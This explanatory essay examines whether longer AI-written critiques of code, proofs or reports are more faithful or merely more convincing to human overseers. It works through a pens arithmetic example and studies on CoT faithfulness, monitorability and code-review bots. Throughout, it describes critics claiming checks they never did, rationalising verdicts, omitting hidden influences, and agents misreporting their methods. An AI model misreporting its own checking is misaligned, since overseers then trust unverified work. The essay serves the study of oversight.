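# Is a Longer AI Critique More Faithful, or Only More Convincing to Human Overseers?

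## What AI critics do and what makes a critique long

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, writes an assessment of it and gives a verdict. The work may be a program, a proof or a report, and often another AI system produced it. The verdict may be a decision to accept or reject, a score, or a choice between two answers. The critique is the text that the critic shows its reader, and the overseer is the person who reads it to decide whether to trust the work. Research papers also use the names "verifier" and "judge" for critics.

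Take a small piece of work. A warehouse has 12 boxes of 24 pens, removes 35 damaged pens and shares the rest equally among 11 schools. An AI system writes that 12 × 24 = 288, that 288 − 35 = 263, and that each school therefore gets 263 ÷ 11, or about 23.9 pens. The second step is wrong: the subtraction gives 253, and 253 ÷ 11 is exactly 23. A critic could write:

> The first step, 12 × 24 = 288, is right. The second is wrong because 288 − 35 is 253, not 263 as the solution has it. The verdict is to reject the solution.

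Anyone can confirm this critique in a few seconds. An overseer can't confirm a critique of a forty-page proof that quickly, and reads the critique partly to avoid reading the proof. A long critique then looks like evidence of a lot of checking, though the critic may have checked little.

### Why people rely on critics

Models now produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Developers there submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes are added to the product. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to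 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review was thin, and the share of pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, but they warn that this coarse measure misses many defects.

That company is unusually keen, but AI critics are common elsewhere too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational in the summer of 2026, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on code they were reviewing. Among those who answered a question about how they respond, 89% had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant. Even so, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was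 insufficient after they had relied on AI, and 28% found the AI's feedback hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

Mathematics has a more severe version of the same problem. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, and that 14 other proofs had needed repairs. A person or an AI critic has to read the results that lack a complete Lean proof.

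AI companies now sell critics as products. Anthropic launched one for code in March 2026, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) attributes the need for it to a 200% increase in code output per engineer at the company in a year. When a programmer opens a pull request, several copies of the model search it for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms, and post the remaining findings as comments ranked by severity. This takes about 20 minutes on average. Inside Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool gives each finding a label such as "important" or "nit" (a minor fault), but it does not approve or block pull requests, and a person decides whether to merge.

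OpenAI runs a similar reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that it automatically reviews every pull request inside the company and that by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 external ones a day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. At Anthropic, engineers marked less than 1% of the findings from the company's own reviewer as incorrect.

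These numbers are encouraging, but they measure what readers did with the comments, and readers can act on comments that are wrong. One developer told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments make no sense but look reasonable on the surface, so people change the code to match and introduce new problems.

### From the work to the verdict

A critic usually receives a task and an answer to it. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which the model receives a math problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. The model is instructed to review the paragraphs one by one and finish with the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. The numbering starts at zero, so the right verdict in the pens example is 1.

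The critic then generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using a calculation that takes in the problem, the solution and the part of the critique it has already written. A written check can therefore affect the verdict. For example, once the critic has written "288 − 35 = 253", every later calculation can use that result, and the mismatch with 263 makes a rejection more likely.

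The model's verdict need not depend on the reasoning it writes first, though. The problem and the solution are also in its input, and it can produce "accept" or "reject" from those alone. It can also write what looks like a check, such as "288 − 35 = 263, which is correct", by copying the number it was supposed to test. Zhou and colleagues found failures like this in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one case, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the right result is x + 59. The critique went over the step again and accepted it without redoing the arithmetic. An overseer who skims would probably count that as a check.

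If the written text does not carry the verdict, the model's internal calculations could. The calculation behind each token passes through a series of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B), and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. These encode information about the text so far, and the calculations for later tokens use the activations of earlier ones, so information from the solution can affect the verdict without ever being written out. The overseer normally doesn't see the activations, but researchers can record them and train a small classifier, known as a probe, to read information from them, such as whether a solution is likely to be correct. Researchers can also alter the activations and check whether the verdict changes.

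### Private reasoning and the critique on show

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before they write their answer. The overseer may see all of the chain of thought, a summary of it, or none of it. The critique is the text the overseer is meant to read.

In some experiments, a model's chain of thought and its critique are the same text. When Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched off, the paragraph-by-paragraph review served as both. With thinking switched on, the model reasons first and then writes a response, which can leave out most of the reasoning or tidy it up, so a result about one text may not hold for the other.

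A product can label part of a critique as reasoning. Each finding in Anthropic's code review tool has an expandable section, which the product's documentation, *Code Review*, calls "extended reasoning". The section is meant to explain why the model flagged the issue and how it verified the problem. Because it is written for the overseer, it is part of the critique. If it contains the sentence "I traced this value back to the login function", that sentence is a claim about a check, and the overseer still needs some other reason to believe that the model traced the value.

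### What training rewards

Developers can use an ordinary language model as a critic by asking it for a review. To get a better critic, they often use reinforcement learning. The model writes many critiques, and a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward. Training then makes the kinds of text that scored well more likely, so the critiques the model learns to write depend heavily on the scoring rule.

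One common rule rewards a correct verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematical experts score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The critic lists the issues it finds and gives its own score. If the expert's score is *s* and the critic's is *s′*, the reward is

1 − |*s′* − *s*|

provided that the critique follows the required format. A critic that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored at 0.5 earns 0.5, and a critic that matches the expert earns the full 1. The rule compares two numbers and pays no attention to the list of issues, a weakness that Shao and colleagues went on to address with a second reviewer.

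The other common rule rewards human approval. The best-known early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Paid contractors compared several critiques of the same code, usually code in which they had planted a bug themselves. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and OpenAI then trained the critic to score well with the reward model. Today, Anthropic's tool collects a weaker version of this signal through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every comment, and Anthropic uses the counts to tune the reviewer. Under this rule, the reward can reflect only what raters can see and judge. Neither rule uses the model's activations or tests whether a written check contributed to the verdict.

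Developers also decide how much of a critic's output people should see. Trębacz and colleagues distinguish a critic that scores another model's work during training from one that writes for people. The first can raise many false alarms, because missed errors do more harm there. People stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, so the second should comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of verifying the comment plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that this reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs. A short review from such a system may therefore mean that the critic found few problems, or that it found many and most didn't meet the threshold for being shown.

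### Three kinds of length

"A longer critique" can mean at least three things, and they come apart easily.

A critic can do more private reasoning without changing what the overseer sees. The pens critic, for example, might work the subtraction three different ways in its chain of thought and then publish exactly the two-step critique above. Trębacz and colleagues varied this kind of length by giving the reviewer larger or smaller reasoning budgets. At each budget, they counted how many code problems it found out of a set that people had already confirmed.

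A critic can also make more separate claims. It might add that 23.9 is an impossible number of pens to hand to a school, and that the solution never states its units. McAleese and colleagues varied length in this sense. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

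where each highlighted passage is a quotation from the code with a comment attached. Turning up the modifier favours critiques that complain about more things. At the usual setting a critique had about four highlights.

The critic can also spend more words on each claim. The complaint about the second step could read: "To verify this step, I carefully recomputed the subtraction. Taking 30 from 288 leaves 258, and taking away a further 5 leaves 253. The solution gives 263, which is too high by 10." This is still one claim, but the intermediate result of 258 helps the overseer follow the subtraction. The word "carefully" doesn't help the overseer follow it, though it may well make the passage more reassuring.

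Developers notice the last two kinds separately. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 53% said that AI comments were too verbose or complex at least half the time, while 39% said that there were too many of them that often. The remedies also differ. Anthropic suggests that teams list at most five minor findings and give only a count of the rest, which shortens the review but not the individual comments.

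Studies often vary only one of these and report the result as a finding about length or "more checking". But an experiment on reasoning budgets is weak evidence about what happens when a critic pads its sentences. Other comparisons change several things at once. For example, one of the prompts that Zhou and colleagues tested instructs the critic to elaborate on its analysis, recalculate and be as critical as possible. With that prompt, Qwen3-8B used about 27% more computation per problem than with the basic prompt and located more of the errors. The extra text may have helped, but so may the instructions to recalculate and to be critical.

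## How faithful, correct and convincing critiques differ

A critique is correct if its verdict is right and the problems it lists are real. It is faithful if it accurately represents what produced the verdict, and convincing if it raises a reader's confidence in the verdict, rightly or wrongly.

The distinction between faithful and convincing comes from research on explaining language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls explanations "plausible" if they convince people and "faithful" if they reflect the model's true reasoning process, and objects that many researchers confuse the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also separates plausibility from correctness. Under its definition, an explanation can convince people of a model's answer whether or not the answer is right or the explanation is faithful.

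Faithfulness is by far the hardest of the three to check. An overseer can test correctness by redoing the work, and a researcher can measure how convincing a critique is by asking readers. But faithfulness depends on how the text relates to a process inside the model. Readers don't see that process, so when they rate an explanation highly, they are rating its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation.

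### Four critiques of the pens problem

In the pens problem, the AI system's solution takes 35 damaged pens from 288 and gets 263 instead of 253, so each of the 11 schools gets about 23.9 pens and not 23. A short critique could read:

> 288 − 35 is 253, not 263. Reject.

Suppose that the critic did the subtraction, got 253 and rejected the solution because of the mismatch. The critique is then correct and faithful. A longer critique could show more recalculation:

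> 12 × 24 = 240 + 48 = 288, so the first line is right. For the second line, 288 − 30 = 258 and 258 − 5 = 253, but the solution has 263. Adding back confirms the error, since 263 + 35 is 298, not 288. With 253 pens, each of the 11 schools gets exactly 23. I reject the solution.

Suppose that this critic worked out each number as it wrote and based its verdict on the results. Its critique is also correct and faithful, and a reader has more to follow. Another critic might copy the solution's numbers and describe the copying as a check:

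> I carefully rechecked every line of this solution. The multiplication gives 288, as stated. The subtraction gives 263, as stated. I then confirmed the division, which gives about 23.9 pens per school. I have now verified every step. Accept.

This critic never subtracted anything. Its verdict is wrong and its account of the checking is false. A fourth critic might reach the right verdict by a shortcut:

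> I checked each calculation in this solution line by line. The working contains an arithmetic error, so the final answer is wrong. I recommend rejecting the solution.

Suppose this critic only found that 263 does not divide evenly by 11, and rejected the solution because a school can't receive a fraction of a pen. Its verdict is correct, but it never did the line-by-line check.

| Critique | Correct verdict? | Faithful? | Convincing to a reader who skims? |
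|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Recalculating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | No | No | Yes |
| Shortcut | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column is a guess about one kind of reader. Someone who redoes the subtraction will trust the short critique at once and reject the one that copies.

A critique can also be faithful and wrong. If a critic writes "288 − 30 is 268 and 268 − 5 is 263, so this line is right" and accepts the solution because of that slip, the critique accurately shows the reason for its verdict, but it would not convince anyone who checked the arithmetic. If the shortcut critic had written only "Checked line by line. Reject.", its critique would be correct without being faithful or very convincing.

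Faithfulness matters even when the verdict is right, because the shortcut critic will go wrong on other cases in ways that its critique conceals. If the solution had given 264 pens, which is 11 too many, the division would have come out at exactly 24 and the critic would have accepted it. If the problem had specified 36 damaged pens, a correct solution would have reached 252 pens and about 22.9 per school, and the critic would have rejected it. An overseer who knew about the shortcut could predict both mistakes, while one who believed the critic had checked each line would expect neither.

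The wording of a critique doesn't show whether it is faithful. A different critic could decide to reject as soon as it reached "23.9 pens" and then write the recalculating critique word for word. That critique would be unfaithful, because the subtraction given as the reason for the verdict did not affect it.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that is supposed to highlight the parts of a text that mattered to a model's answer. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the explanations look sillier when the model is wrong, but they would learn nothing about the model's reasoning. Similarly, if a critic happened to write longer critiques whenever its verdict was right, overseers who trusted the long ones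 would do well even if the critic had invented every check in them. So an experiment in which longer critiques help people make better decisions would not by itself show that those critiques are more faithful.

### Four questions about a check

Whether a critique is faithful depends largely on its individual checks. An overseer can ask four questions about each:

1. Did the critic state the check?
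2. Did the critic perform it, whether in the text, with a tool or inside the model?
3. Was the result right?
4. Did the verdict depend on the result?

If a different result would have changed the verdict, a written check is load-bearing. Otherwise it is decorative.

A yes to one question does not settle the others. A critic can perform a check without writing it out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports how much eleven models needed written reasoning for various tasks. Most needed it for multi-digit multiplication, but GPT-5.5 needed it only partly and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly at all. A critic that strong can presumably subtract 35 from 288 without writing out the steps, so the short critique's length is not evidence that the critic skipped the subtraction.

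The reverse problem, in which a model describes work it never did, is common in at least one setting close to criticism. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Each system carried out the research, wrote it up and reviewed its own report. An AI judge, which the researchers had validated against human experts, then compared the reports with the code and logs. In 72.1% of the 800 runs, the system described a method that its code did not implement. In 82.5%, it recorded a critical flaw during its self-review but did not revise its conclusion. In those runs, the system performed the check it described and got the right result, but its conclusion did not depend on that result.

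Readers can spot that failure by comparing the review with the conclusion. A check that agrees with the verdict but did not produce it is harder to spot. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, who found that models can solve a problem by a shortcut while also following the written procedure, and that the two paths converge in the later layers. A critic could therefore do the subtraction correctly on the page while the fraction of a pen determined its verdict. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that models' reasoning on maths problems mixes many decorative steps with a few that influence the answer. Its method is approximate and can miss some causal routes, so a step it marks as decorative may still have influenced the answer.

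Producing text can also help a model even if the text's meaning plays no part. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses evidence that models do better on some reasoning tasks after producing filler such as a row of dots, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of internal calculation. If that happens in critics, a longer critique could come with a more accurate verdict even though its sentences describe nothing that affected the verdict. The paper also presents a rival view that a model's written steps on hard problems are part of the calculation, and that readers can follow them for that reason. The two views imply different effects on the verdict when someone changes the words but keeps the length the same.

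### Rationalisation and bad reasoning

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving reasons for a verdict that the critic had already reached on other grounds. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes it as plausible-sounding reasoning that a model generates after determining its answer and that does not affect the decision. Bad reasoning does affect the decision, but it contains mistakes.

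The same sentence can be a reasoning error or a rationalisation. Suppose a critic writes "288 − 35 is 263, so this line is right" and accepts the solution. If it made a subtraction error and relied on the result, it reasoned badly. If it had already decided to accept the solution because it looked tidy, and then wrote the line to match, it rationalised. Once someone points out the mistake, a critic that reasoned badly should reject the solution, but one that rationalised may keep its verdict and find another reason for it.

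Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried to count how often models reach correct answers with unfaithful reasoning, or wrong answers with faithful reasoning. They collected reasoning from four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on questions in logic, factual knowledge, maths and biology, and had two experts label each piece. Of the 790 correct answers, 185 (23%) came with unfaithful reasoning. Of the 393 wrong answers, 189 (48%) came with faithful reasoning. A correct answer was therefore some evidence that the reasoning was faithful, but far from proof.

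These four models were solving problems, not reviewing other work, and all of them are now old. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection also applies to the labels, because the experts judged faithfulness by reading. They looked for signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations, which a fluent rationalisation may not show. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, and they use these signs as a practical substitute. The counts are good evidence that one property can occur without the other, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

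A more revealing approach is to ask a model the same question in two ways that should get opposite answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,834 pairs of comparison questions. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the response they show, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the response they show for this question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader might accept either argument on its own, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and found an argument to fit.

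Across the 15 leading models in the study, the share of pairs that showed this pattern ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o mini. Reasoning length was almost uncorrelated with it (0.009). Arcuschin and colleagues caution that unfaithful reasoning may not be the cause, since a change of wording may also change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from different facts. They also treat consistent answers as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, a critic that always rejected solutions with fractional pens would be consistent, but its claim to have checked every line would still be false.

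### A formal definition and its problem

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied AI critics that compare two summaries of a document and explain their preference. They give a formula for a faithful explanation, which in words is

Pr(verdict | evidence, explanation) = Pr(verdict | evidence)

where Pr(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The evidence is the document and the summaries, without irrelevant details such as a label naming the author. The formula requires that, for someone who already knows the evidence, reading the explanation should not change the probability of any verdict. The thought behind it is that the verdict and the explanation should both come from the evidence, so that the explanation carries no trace of a hidden influence.

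But the formula fails for a critic whose written reasoning really steers its verdict. Suppose that a critic reviews the pens solution many times, and that its text varies from run to run. In 80% of the runs it writes 288 − 35 = 253 and rejects the solution, and in the other 20% it slips, writes 263 and accepts. Then

Pr(reject | evidence) = 0.8

Pr(reject | evidence, critique with 253) = 1

Pr(reject | evidence, critique with 263) = 0

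The probabilities differ, so the critic counts as unfaithful, even though its verdict comes entirely from its written calculation. Another critic might pick its verdict at random, with an 80% chance of rejection, and always attach the same paragraph about how carefully it checked. The paragraph has nothing to do with the verdict, so the probability of rejection is 0.8 with or without it, and this critic counts as faithful.

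Hidden influences cause the same problem, because the formula favours a critic that conceals the influence over one that discloses it. Suppose a critic accepts any solution labelled "written by an expert" and rejects the rest. If its critique mentions the label, the critique reveals the verdict and the equation fails. If it writes the same stock paragraph in every case, the equation holds.

The formula has a further problem when a critic always produces the same output from the same input, as in the setting Tapwal and colleagues used. Once the whole input is fixed, labels included, every verdict has a probability of 0 or 1 before anyone reads the explanation, so any explanation satisfies the formula. These objections don't undermine their experiments, which changed irrelevant details to see whether verdicts and explanations changed, rather than testing the formula directly. However, their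 proposed remedy requires the critic to write notes first and score the summaries using only those notes. Wherever the notes vary and the scores vary with them, the remedy would be unfaithful by their own formula.

In terms of information theory, the formula requires that the explanation and the verdict share no information beyond what the evidence already gives. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves something close to the opposite requirement for monitoring. Written reasoning can help a monitor predict a feature of a model's output, beyond what the prompt reveals, only if the reasoning and the output share information that the prompt doesn't give. The paper also points out that sharing this information isn't enough to make the reasoning useful to a monitor, and that a post-hoc explanation of the output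 can share it too. So observing which texts go with which verdicts can't settle whether a critique is faithful.

### A counterfactual definition

A better definition depends on what would have happened if something had been different. *TaCo* (2023) is mainly about erasing information so that classifiers can't detect protected attributes, but part of its method explains a model's predictions using the principle that if A is the reason for B, then B would not have happened without A. The standard notation distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. As *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains, Pr(V | R = r) is the probability of V in the cases where R happens to equal r, while Pr(V | do(R = r)) is its probability when someone sets R to r.

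For a critic, the second quantity is the useful one. Critiques that contain "253" may usually end in rejection because the written number led to the verdict, or because some earlier calculation inside the model produced both. To tell these apart, a researcher can insert the number and let the critic write on from there. The effect of the written subtraction on the verdict is

Pr(reject | work, do(written result = 253)) − Pr(reject | work, do(written result = 263))

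This difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the critic that follows its own arithmetic and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the critic with the stock paragraph, so the faithful critic now scores higher.

The definition of a faithful critique can build on this. A critique is faithful to the extent that

- the critic performed the checks that the critique gives as grounds for the verdict,
- the verdict would have been different if those checks had come out differently, and
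- the critique mentions the other main factors that would have changed the verdict if they had been different.

The words "to the extent that" follow Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful because every explanation simplifies. They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or input.

Applying the definition takes some care. The critic behind the short critique may have subtracted internally, in which case editing its text would show no effect even though the critique is faithful. A researcher can edit the solution instead. If the solution gives 264 pens and 24 per school, a critic that really subtracts will still reject it, while the critic that only tests whether the number divides by 11 will accept it. (Correcting the solution to 253 would not separate them, since 253 also divides by 11.)

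Backup checks make faithfulness hard to test for a different reason. The recalculating critique finds the error by subtracting and again by adding back. If a researcher alters only one of these results, the other still exposes the error and the verdict stays the same. Each check would then seem to have no effect on the verdict, so the researcher has to alter both at once.

The requirement to mention other main factors also needs a way to trace how a factor works. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, split the effect of a hint on a model's answer into two parts, and the same split works for a critic that sees the label "written by an expert". Let *c* be the critique that the critic writes without the label and *c′* the one it writes with the label, both cut off before the verdict. Then

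direct effect = Pr(accept | work with label, *c*) − Pr(accept | work without label, *c*)

indirect effect = Pr(accept | work without label, *c′*) − Pr(accept | work without label, *c*)

A large direct effect means that the label influences the verdict independently of the written checks. A large indirect effect means that the label changes the written checks, which then change the verdict, though the critic may never mention the label. Zaman and Srivastava would hesitate to call that omission unfaithful, since an explanation can be incomplete without misrepresenting anything, but other researchers apply a stricter standard.

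Researchers can only approximate most of this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions, that their conclusions vary across tasks and models, and that validating the tests remains an open problem.

### Two arguments about length

The case for thinking that a longer critique shows more of what produced its verdict needs three premises:

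1. Longer critiques contain more real checking.
2. The verdict depends on the written checks.
3. The critique names whatever else influenced the verdict.

The case for thinking that extra length mainly persuades needs two:

4. Training does not reward performed checks as such.
5. Readers give credit for length itself.

The argument for faithfulness requires all of its premises to be true, and each can fail while the others hold. The copying critique is long but contains no real checking. A critic can also do real checking that never affects its verdict. Even when the verdict depends on the written checks, the critique can leave out something else that mattered.

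Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found exactly this last combination in models that diagnose patients. They looked at cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning could not be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a detail such as the patient's sex. If *p* is the rate with the detail and *q* the lower rate without it, the detail must have influenced at least

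(*p* − *q*) / *p*

of the correct answers. A model that is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it owes at least a fifth of its correct answers to the detail. For the patient's sex the figure was at least 19%, and the models almost never mentioned that it had affected their answer. Diagnosis is not criticism, but the result shows that reasoning can be indispensable to an answer and still omit one of the main influences on it.

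The argument for persuasion also has gaps. Rewarding only correct verdicts, as in the basic scoring rule that Shao and colleagues describe, indirectly rewards checking whenever it helps the critic reach the right verdict. But it gives the critic no direct reason to prefer performing a check over merely describing one, or a sound reason over a wrong one that happens to support the right verdict. Shen and colleagues attribute one of their results to this kind of training. On their maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but wrote unfaithful reasoning more often (26% against 22%). They didn't test that explanation by training a model differently.

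The premise about readers doesn't show that length misleads anyone either, unless some of the added text is empty. If every added sentence described a check that the critic's verdict depended on, readers would be right to credit it. Evidence on this premise can also come from tests of the work under review instead of the critique. Tapwal and colleagues found that padding with redundant words could sway AI critics, but they padded the summaries being reviewed, not the critiques.

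Both conclusions can be true of the same critique. Suppose a critic's short critique states two checks, both of which it performed, and its long critique states ten, of which it performed five. Suppose also that the verdict depends on every check performed and on nothing else. The long critique then reports more of the checks that produced the verdict, five rather than two. But a reader who believes the critic performed all ten will trust the verdict more than the checking warrants. An overseer who uses the critique as a list of places to look gets three more checks that were actually performed and loses some time on the ones that weren't. For an overseer who uses it to decide whether to read the work at all, the five unperformed checks are a reason to skip parts that nobody has examined.

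## Does more checking find more real errors?

The case for trusting longer critiques starts from the premise that they contain more real checking. One way to test this is to count the real errors critics find as they make more claims, reason for longer in private, or spend more words on each claim. The test also has to count false claims, because a critic can find more real errors just by guessing more often, but it should then make more false claims too.

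### More claims

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to run the best-known early experiment on the number of claims a critique makes. Contractors planted the bugs and, to keep them hard to find, tried to make sure that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors judged four critiques at a time, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, missed a severe problem, invented a problem or contained a nitpick.

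Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug. Longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

OpenAI controlled this trade-off through the search CriticGPT uses to find the best critique. The search forces the critic to start a highlighted passage and generates four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to add another highlight, and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, which the search ranks by reward score plus a bonus for each highlight.

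A larger bonus for each highlight in a critique favors longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four has a score of 0.7. A bonus of 0.1 per highlight brings the totals to 1.2 and 1.1, so the short critique ranks higher, but a bonus of 0.2 brings them to 1.4 and 1.5, so the long one does. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights. The more comprehensive critiques also contained more spurious claims.

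Teams of people and critics did better than this curve. In each team, a contractor received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could edit it. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though people working alone had the fewest. The evidence on invented bugs and nitpicks is weaker than the evidence on comprehensiveness, because raters agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique named a known bug.

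A simple calculation shows the same kind of trade-off. Suppose each claim has a 20% chance of identifying the bug and a 10% chance of being false, and that claims are independent. A critique with *n* claims identifies the bug with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ and includes at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With 2, 5 and 10 claims, the chance of identifying the bug is 36%, 67% and 89%, and the chance of including a false claim is 19%, 41% and 65%. A long critique is therefore much more likely to include a false claim, even though each claim is still only 10% likely to be false.

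Independence is unrealistic, because all the claims come from one critic with one understanding of the code. Suppose instead that the critic understands only 40% of programs well enough to find the bug. On those programs each claim has a 50% chance of naming it, and on the others no claim does. The average is still 20% per claim, but extra claims soon stop helping:

| Number of claims | Names the bug (independent claims) | Names the bug (shared blind spot) | Includes a false claim |
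|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 65% |

Even different models can miss the same errors. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI agents 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. If the agents had failed independently, fewer than one flaw should have escaped all eight, but 23 did. Some of those flaws may be very hard to find, or the grading may have been too strict. Still, claims from a single critic presumably have more in common than claims from eight different models.

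A critic's later claims also tend to be less useful than its first ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of the bugs its AI reviewers caught appeared among the first three findings.

### Newer critics

Current critics invent fewer bugs than CriticGPT, which is now two years old. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models search 20 code repositories and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. The share of those bugs that a model found depended mostly on how many findings it reported (correlation 0.94). The share of findings that matched a fixed bug barely changed and never exceeded 8.1%.

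Most of the unmatched findings were still real. A panel of AI judges, which agreed well with a human grader, rated about 85% of all findings as valid. So the extra claims reflect real checking, but Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years.

The number of findings a model reports doesn't fully determine how many real bugs it catches. Muse Spark 1.3 reported 8,372 findings and caught 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 15.2% with 5,019 findings. Muse Spark was also one of three models with clearly lower validity, between 64% and 73%.

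Asking for more findings helps some critics much more than others. Yang, He and colleagues tested reviewers on 1,000 code changes with known bugs, half caught by human reviewers before the code was merged and half found only afterwards. On the bugs caught before merging, a prompt that asked for comprehensive findings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 2.7 to 3.9 findings per review, and the share of known bugs that appeared in its top ten findings rose from 66.6% to 74.2%. Claude Opus 5, which was already reporting nearly everything it could find, went from 5.8 findings to 9.3, but its share rose only from 86.0% to 87.2%.

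In a newer result from the same study, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs with its top five findings. Adding the bugs that human reviewers had caught brings the total to 82.1%. By design, the reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half, and the model caught 64.2% of the ones they missed. The total combines separate results, so it doesn't measure how well people and the model work together.

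A more elaborate system can catch more flaws by reporting more findings. In the security study, Yang, Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 alone and inside a review system that Anthropic designed for security work. The system reported 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5 and caught 81.5% of the flaws instead of 73.8%, at about ten times the typical cost, but its first finding was no more likely to be the right one. It also caught six of the flaws that all eight agents had missed, though each of those reports contained between 14 and 32 findings.

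Other recent work has found the older trade-off. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that an agent pressed to look again for missed bugs produced more noise, while a single-pass reviewer missed some bugs. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewer with a separate step that removes comments the code contradicts. It found 12% to 20% of the known issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. Two less selective reviewers found 23% to 29% of the issues, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one.

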